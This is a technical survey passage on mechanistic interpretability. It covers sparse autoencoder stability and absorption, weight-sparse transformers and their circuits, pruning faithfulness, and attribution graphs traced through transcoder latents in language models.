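Agreement between seeds can distinguish a trained model from a random one when AutoInterp scores do not. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed, while AutoInterp scores could remain high. For similar reasons, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

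Standard benchmarks can also give nearly the same scores to two SAEs that have almost no closely matching latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already came close to the reference on reconstruction and probing.

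### Splitting and absorption

Even stable latents can have errors that recur in every run. A broad latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrow ones in a larger SAE, as the base64 latent did in Anthropic's one-layer model. Absorption can be just as systematic. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from Chanin and others (2024), in which one latent represents words starting with L and another represents the token "lion".

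The training loss can favour absorption. Suppose that "lion" contains two perpendicular features of strength 1, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. Two accurate latents would rebuild the activation with a total activity of 2. A single "lion" latent that points halfway between the two features can do it alone, with an activity of

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41.$$

The reconstruction is perfect whether one latent fires or two, so the sparsity penalty favours one, and under TopK this frees a place in the budget. The SAE then has to learn to keep the initial-letter latent off for "lion". A better optimizer wouldn't fix this, because absorption lowers the loss. More data may not help either, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

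Leask and others (2025) questioned whether latents are basic units. According to Paulo and Belrose, the study used a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", to break the first SAE's latents into more specific features. If a latent can be divided again, its neat description doesn't show that the model uses it as a single unit.

Averaging over latents can hide a further problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of SAEs and weighted each latent by its dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

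$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}.$$

In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. The most dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them duplicated one another. Ordinary AutoInterp gives every latent equal weight and usually scores a small random sample. A sample of 200 from 73,728 latents, as in the frozen controls, has less than a 3% chance of including even one of a given ten. The average score can therefore be high even if the latents that matter most on each input are poorly understood.

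### The case for real features behind the scores

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that instability and splitting are what one should expect if true features exist and SAEs are too small to hold them all. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed features, and prove that a good enough SAE will recover the most common ones first. If $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is present, an SAE with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover it when

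$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

with the features numbered from most to least common and $C$ a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of everything the SAE has no room for.

This fits the synthetic results with unequal frequencies, where the SAEs found mainly common features. With equal frequencies, the SAEs had room for all 3,200 features, so the sum was zero and the theory would predict full recovery, which only TopK achieved. The other types may have failed because of how they apply sparsity or how training went, which better SAEs could fix.

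The theory also predicts that features in a small SAE will persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. For principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

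They also found cases where splitting reversed. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so allowing too few active latents may cause much of the splitting.

This is the best evidence so far that SAEs converge on something real, but it covers only about 2,900 latents (70% of 4,096), or 2% of those in the largest SAE. The models produce embeddings rather than text, so the result may not carry over to the middle layers of a language model. The proof for nested features assumes that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one, which prevents the cancellation in the "lion" example. It is not yet known whether real features behave this way.

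Improved SAEs have had mixed results. TopK had an advantage on synthetic data but not on Gemma, where its frozen controls were about as competitive as those of other SAE types. Older SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty are much more stable than TopK SAEs. In GPT-2, only 0.3% of their latents were unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. JumpReLU SAEs came closer to combining stability with high explained variance.

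Gerasimov and colleagues also collected latents from several runs, built an SAE from the ones that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE, and its AutoInterp score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. The method requires training several SAEs first.

Paulo and Belrose take the more modest view that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and should not be read as a complete list of the features a model uses. Such a decomposition is enough for many purposes. Detecting a particular topic, for example, requires only one latent that tracks it reliably, even if another seed would have produced a different one. But an SAE can't be relied on to show that a model lacks some feature, since about a third of the latents in one run may be missing from eight others. It also doesn't support the strong claim that SAEs expose the same units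 as a model designed for interpretability would.

### Missing controls for designed models

Readability scores for designed models could be inflated in the same way. Part of the evidence that MoE-X, MoWE and the Sparse Transformer are interpretable comes from descriptions that a language model wrote and judged. The published comparisons are between trained models, and nobody appears to have scored an untrained copy of any of the three. A random network with equally few active neurons might well contain many neurons that respond to a single word, and these would be easy to describe. MoWE's test with borrowed descriptions guards against vague wording, but a precise description of a trivial neuron would still pass.

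The frozen encoder gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Like an MLP with random keys, it responds to random directions and keeps only strong responses. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the Sparse Transformer's neurons averaged 0.866. Training probably accounts for much of the Sparse Transformer's score, although that score comes from children's stories, which are easier to describe than the web pages used for the frozen encoder. Training small models with their keys or values frozen would test this directly. The Sparse Transformer would be a practical place to start because it has only five layers and would take little compute to train.

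If a designed model did poorly on such a control, we would doubt whether its neurons represent anything more interesting than single words, but we would still know that the model computes with them. If an SAE did poorly, we would also doubt whether the model uses the SAE's latents at all. Two Sparse Transformers trained from different random seeds might learn different neurons, but each set would be a correct account of its own model, whereas two SAEs that disagree are describing the same model.

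## Weight-sparse transformers and their small circuits

MoE-X and the Sparse Transformer limit how many neurons can be active, but each neuron still reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. Someone who knows what every neuron responds to may therefore still be unable to trace how one affects another. In OpenAI's weight-sparse study, published in November 2025, Gao and colleagues instead limited the number of connections. Their main evidence is about the computation between units, which the other designs do the least to explain.

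### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models have roughly the same structure as GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. The team trained them on Python code written by GPT-4 models, using a standard optimizer. After every update, the team set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The next update applied to all the weights, so a zeroed weight could return if it became large enough to displace another. Training started with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights usually fell over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

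The team also limits activations, but only mildly, allowing a quarter of the values to be nonzero at each point where units read or write. One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based on the latest token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

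Sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since each neuron then had fewer connections and the nonzero weights could be placed in more possible positions. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### The 16-fold result

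In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

A circuit's size is the number of edges left once the team has frozen every node it can at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel, so a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes three nodes and two edges. To decide which nodes to freeze, the team gives each one an on–off switch and trains the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

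$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes still on. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. A final search finds the smallest $k$ that reaches the target loss. The usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

Gao and colleagues applied this procedure to a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, using a range of targets. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

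Counting edges favours a sparse model, however. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model in which each neuron reads two channels has 20. Both have the same number of units to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, similarly found that removing 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer left circuits with about a third or a ninth as many weights, but slightly more nodes.

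Zhang removed weights after training, so the result may not apply to models trained to be sparse. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories and counted the nodes in their circuits. On two tasks, all three of his sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given task loss. On a third task, two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. Weight-sparse training therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes too, though Drori did not match his models for size.

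The 16-fold figure also depends on building the dense model's circuits from its raw neurons and channels. Gao and colleagues did not train an SAE or a transcoder on the dense model and look for circuits among its latents, so their result shows that weight sparsity improves on ordinary neurons but leaves open whether it improves on SAEs. Raw neurons may be a stronger baseline than they seem, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* got similar results with neurons and transcoders. But nobody has measured how much SAE latents would narrow the 16-fold gap.

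### How the model closes a string

The circuits also have to make sense to a person. Gao and colleagues spent about a day trying to understand each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The clearest one, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In this model's vocabulary, `("` and `('` are each a single token, and each activates its own residual channel. Each channel connects by one edge to a different neuron in the first MLP, so one neuron detects double quotes and the other detects single quotes.

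Both neurons then write to the same two channels, which takes four more edges. Both add a positive number to the first channel, so it is active after either kind of quote. In the second channel, the double-quote neuron adds a positive number and the single-quote neuron adds a negative one, so the sign indicates which kind of quote it was.

An attention head in layer 10 carries this information forward. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies more of the value from tokens whose keys match well. Here the key comes from the channel that detects any quote, and the value comes from the channel that records its type, which takes one edge each. The query is nearly constant. Suppose it is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening quote and 0 at 50 other tokens. The softmax then gives the quote a weight of

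$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 50} \approx 0.98,$$

so the head copies almost nothing else. The ninth edge writes the result to a channel that raises the probability of the matching quote.

This is a complete algorithm, and every step in it is a weight in the model, so a reader does not have to trust a second network's approximation, as they would with a transcoder. But the two neurons and the head's channels are not reserved for this task. The circuit uses only 9 of their 41 edges to the rest of the model. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

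### A predicted failure in counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model has to know how deeply the list is nested, and it estimates this by averaging. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to all the tokens so far, and the value it copies is large only at opening brackets. If $b$ of the $n$ tokens are opening brackets, the output is roughly proportional to

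$$\frac{b}{n}.$$

A later head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer by using it as a query. The head attends to the list only when the query is large enough to overcome a built-in bias toward attending to nothing. When it does, the model predicts two closing brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count because one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, and so do two among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list would make the model close the list twice, and that a long nested list would dilute the average until the model closed it only once. Both mistakes appeared in the complete model, not just in the pruned circuit.

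Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on the long lists, and sparse and dense models tend to do well and badly on the same tokens. Both findings are some evidence that the two kinds of model solve the task in a similar way. They don't show that the dense models average brackets, since a different method could also fail on long lists.

I consider these predictions stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because they concern inputs that were not used to find it.

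The circuit is also less tidy than the string circuit. The published diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons that also contribute. The circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the omitted units have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

### Circuits that the model does not use

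Pruning can also produce a small, readable circuit that misrepresents the model. Drori showed this with a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes.

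Some nodes also changed their role once the other nodes were removed. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the complete model its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In another circuit, a head spread its attention evenly, although in the complete model it focused on the name.

Drori's clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

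A commenter who works on decomposing model weights suggested that this happens because many nodes in a large network push the output in opposite directions, so a method that can remove any of them can get almost any answer by choosing which to remove. The commenter proposed letting an adversary restore some of the removed nodes, picking the ones that do the most damage, and checking that the circuit still works, as a faithful one should.

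Part of the problem may come from Drori's settings. He set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. With averages, matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. The models also rescale their activations before each layer, so a few remaining nodes can have a much larger effect than they had originally. When Drori prevented this, the circuits grew considerably, but they generalized better in only one of the two models he tested.

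Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. His results matter more for the 16-fold average, which depends on automatic pruning, than for the string and bracket circuits, which Gao and colleagues checked by hand. They pruned both models with the same method, but its errors may not affect them equally. In the vision transformers, Zhang found that rescaling made the dense model's circuits less faithful than the sparsest models' circuits, which biased the comparison in favour of sparsity. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which requires that replacing an irrelevant node's activation with its value on any other text make no difference.

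### Explaining one weight at a time

If a sparse model's connections are meaningful, we should be able to explain a single weight without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on weights sampled from the MLPs of four models. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for those places, such as "the current token is a digit", as Python functions.

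To score a rule, they compare the loss $L_0$ of the intact model with the loss $L_\varnothing$ when the weight is zero everywhere. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies, which gives a loss $L_f$, or only where it does not, which gives $L_{\neg f}$. The two scores are

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

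Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.008, an inverse of 0.2. The rule therefore covers most of the places where the weight matters.

The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Here it is 0.8, and a weight needs 0.75 to pass. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that always applied would get a perfect score. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

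A rule can pass by luck on one sample of text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule on ten more samples. They called a weight robustly interpretable if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Training text | Passed on one new sample | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
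| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | Varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair is the fairest comparison because both models were trained on the same stories. But the published losses cover only the sparse models, so it's unclear whether the two models predict equally well. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules, varying by up to about 30 points on the single-sample test, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

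In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss were robustly interpretable. Some had more specific roles than the neuron they belong to. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and it has separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech has some weights that respond to "said" and "whispered" and others that suppress it on "thought" and "believed".

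Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the robust test. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules could not express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight tokens. A rule about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, is hard to write in this form.

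A passing score shows when a weight matters, but not what it does in those cases. The low scores for dense models also provide little evidence about SAEs, because people who use SAEs already assume that an ordinary model's individual weights can't be interpreted. A comparable test of an SAE or a transcoder would have to score the connections between its latents.

### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that GPUs get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also leaves many neurons dead. The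 team believes that better methods could reduce the extra compute, but that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or reach frontier capabilities.

The largest models in the main comparison have 14.8 million nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions while keeping the circuits readable. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an open problem. Some nodes are also still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept is often spread over several nodes that do other things too. The team suggests much wider models might fix this, since SAEs can have millions of latents while the sparse models have only thousands of units per layer. It's also possible that a little superposition is useful to a model.

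### Bridges to ordinary models

These costs would matter less if a sparse model could explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a pair of maps, called a bridge, before every attention and MLP layer. If $h^d$ is the dense model's activation at some point and $h^s$ is the sparse model's, the bridge consists of

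$$f(h^d) \approx h^s, \qquad g(h^s) \approx h^d.$$

The encoder $f$ applies a linear map and keeps only the largest values, and the decoder $g$ is linear. Together they have the structure of an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

The sparse model is trained differently from an SAE. It has to predict text, translate activations accurately in both directions, and work as a replacement for parts of the dense model. The team runs the dense model up to some layer, translates its activation, and lets the sparse model finish. They also do the reverse, and training penalises any difference between the resulting predictions and the dense model's.

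An SAE does not describe how latents in one layer produce those in the next. In a bridged model, the sparse weights between layers do, but this description is only as good as the bridges. The dense model might compute the same activations differently, and whatever the bridges fail to translate is an error term much like that of an SAE.

Gao and colleagues tested bridges by editing a four-layer dense model. In a bridged sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of an opening quote. They calculated how this channel would change if a double quote became a single one, translated the change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activation. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, using a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, also had the intended effect, but a weaker one. The team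 picked both channels by hand and described the results as preliminary. The results show that bridges can be used to find directions that influence a dense model, as SAEs can, but not that the sparse circuit matches the dense model's own computation.

Bridges make it harder to classify weight sparsity as either a post-hoc method or an interpretable architecture. The dense model is unchanged, as in post-hoc methods, but the explanation comes from a network trained to be readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the work as a complement to the analysis of dense models and suggests extracting sparse circuits from dense models as one way forward. In a short online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to pretrain an interpretable model a downside that the team accepts to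 get clean circuits. Since bridging an entire frontier model would be too expensive, Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal.

### Sparse weights without sparse pretraining

Later methods try to get sparse connections from a finished model at a much lower cost. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

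$$W \approx AB.$$

The numbers passed from $A$ to $B$ serve as new units, each with few connections on either side. When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after they adjusted the remaining nonzero values. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed over 100 times as much text.

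On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the sparse-trained model hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, while the decomposed model's circuits passed this test. However, the weight-sparse training was mild: about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in OpenAI's models, and there was no limit on activations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that decomposition can match the sparsest models.

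Yan and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders, replacing one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters. At equal loss, their circuits had fewer edges, but this measure again favours the sparse method. A transcoder latent usually connects to every input and output, so it can count as thousands of edges. They also report that their circuits used fewer units, which is better evidence. But a unit with few connections may still be hard to describe, and they warn against assuming that their units are monosemantic.

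*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another method, which continues training a finished model until its attention is sparse while keeping the loss at its original level. This changes the model, as a redesign does, but starts from one that is already capable. Deleting weights alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers had no fewer nodes. Zhang suggests that training can organize a model's computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning only removes weights from computation already organized in a dense model. Training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights would test this.

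## Circuits traced through learned features in ordinary models

Weight-sparse training makes computation easier to follow by leaving few connections to trace. Other researchers trace circuits in ordinary transformers, using SAE or transcoder latents as the nodes. If this works well, post-hoc methods can make a model's computation readable as well as its units, and weight-sparse models lose much of their advantage.

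### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia 70M, a small ordinary model. They wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, which left the model's computation unchanged but let them treat every latent and every error term as a node in a circuit.

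To rank the nodes, they use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the node alone takes its value from the other sentence:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Measuring this separately for every node would take too long, so they estimate it as the slope of $m$ with respect to the node multiplied by the change in the node's value. If a latent's activation would rise from 0 to 3 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. They average the slope over ten points between the two values, which makes the estimate more accurate in early layers. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit.

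The team tested this on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 of them. The comparison gives latents an advantage, because their circuits could include error nodes, each of which carries a whole vector instead of a single number. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream sharply reduced the model's performance.

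The circuit that the team interpreted in detail is also less complete. It handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause after the subject and help carry this information to the clause's end. To keep the work manageable, the team limited the circuit to 86 nodes, which gave it a faithfulness of only 0.21.

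Their strongest evidence for the latents comes from a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. A circuit for the classifier contained 67 latents. They inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from each profession.

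| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on only the original biased examples, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The team could not interpret the neurons well enough to sort them by hand, so they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. The result was still much worse. This shows that readable latents can be useful even when the circuit is incomplete. However, gender is an easy cue to recognize, and the team knew that the training data contained it.

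### From a transcoder to a replacement model

Anthropic's researchers scaled up circuit tracing with a new kind of transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

A standard transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $z^{\ell'}$ lists the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

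$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders are useful because models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which every latent represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. The separate transcoders also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer transcoder did not show.

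Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because the team kept only those on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, this much disagreement makes the replacement an unreliable substitute for the original.

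The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their original values. The attention patterns determine how much each head copies from each earlier token. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the match holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to it.

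### Attribution graphs

With those values frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another is linear. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. For example, a "Dallas" latent with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a "Texas" latent. If the "Texas" latent also receives 0.6 from a latent for "state" and 0.9 from an error node, its total input is 3.0. The graph explains 70% of that input, and nobody can trace the rest any further back.

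Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges so that those into each node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the strength of a path is the product of its edges. The total influence of each node on every other node, over paths of all lengths, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

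By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This usually leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

A single concept often has many latents, so people then group related ones by hand. The team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Grouping makes the graph easier to read, but it depends on the reader's judgment.

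### Two-step recall of a state capital

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized the answer or identified the state first. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" latents to "Texas" latents, and from there to latents that promote "Austin". Latents for "capital" activate another group that promotes the names of capitals. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step path is only part of the explanation.

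The researchers labelled and grouped the latents, then tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals stopped Haiku from answering with a capital.

They also gave Haiku the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of latents for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". I find this swap more convincing than the suppression tests, because an edit that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

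The graph for addition was also partly successful. On 36 + 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6.

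In these tests, the researchers usually had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little, which suggests that the latents capture only part of the mechanism. Their editing method also nearly guarantees the direct effects that the graph predicts on other latents, so the later effects and the final answer are better evidence.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. Small disturbances to the local replacement model and the original produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences grew considerably over more layers, so long chains in the graphs are harder to trust.

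Each graph also describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret the weights between latents without reference to any prompt, but many of the largest weights connected latents with no clear relation. Restricting the analysis to latents active in addition problems gave much clearer results. In a weight-sparse model, by contrast, the connections in a circuit are the model's own weights, so they are the same for every prompt.

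### Explaining attention

A graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't show how the model computes those patterns. For example, a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information passing from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why an attention head attends to that token. The head does so because the token follows an earlier "Aunt", and the graph omits this step because it happens inside the attention pattern. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that Haiku copies the letter B from the correct answer, but not how it identifies that answer as correct.

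The missing step can also be broken down into latents. Suppose the vector at the current token is a sum of directions $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, and the vector at an earlier token is a sum of directions $d_j$ with activations $z_j$. Leaving aside rescaling and error terms, the attention score between the tokens is

$$\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, d_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top d_j,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much a pair of latents raises or lowers the score. With 200 active latents at each token, a single head has 40,000 pairs, and several heads may share the work.

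*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov et al., 2026) instead looks for small sets of directions in which an attention head's queries and keys match, which doesn't require an SAE. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al.), released in May 2026, is an interactive tool for examining what a head does across many texts. These methods address the gap directly, but people still have to decide which interactions matter.

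Training a model to have sparse attention can make its circuits smaller. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* applied cross-layer transcoders to ordinary GPT-2 and to a version further trained for sparse attention. Across ten graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attention effects. Transcoders and designed sparsity can therefore complement each other.

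### Circuits without a learned dictionary

Training a dictionary of latents is worthwhile only if it improves on the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline. Marks and colleagues counted the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Each coordinate mixes all the MLP's neurons, so there is no reason for it to have a meaning of its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made from the actual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from output coordinates.

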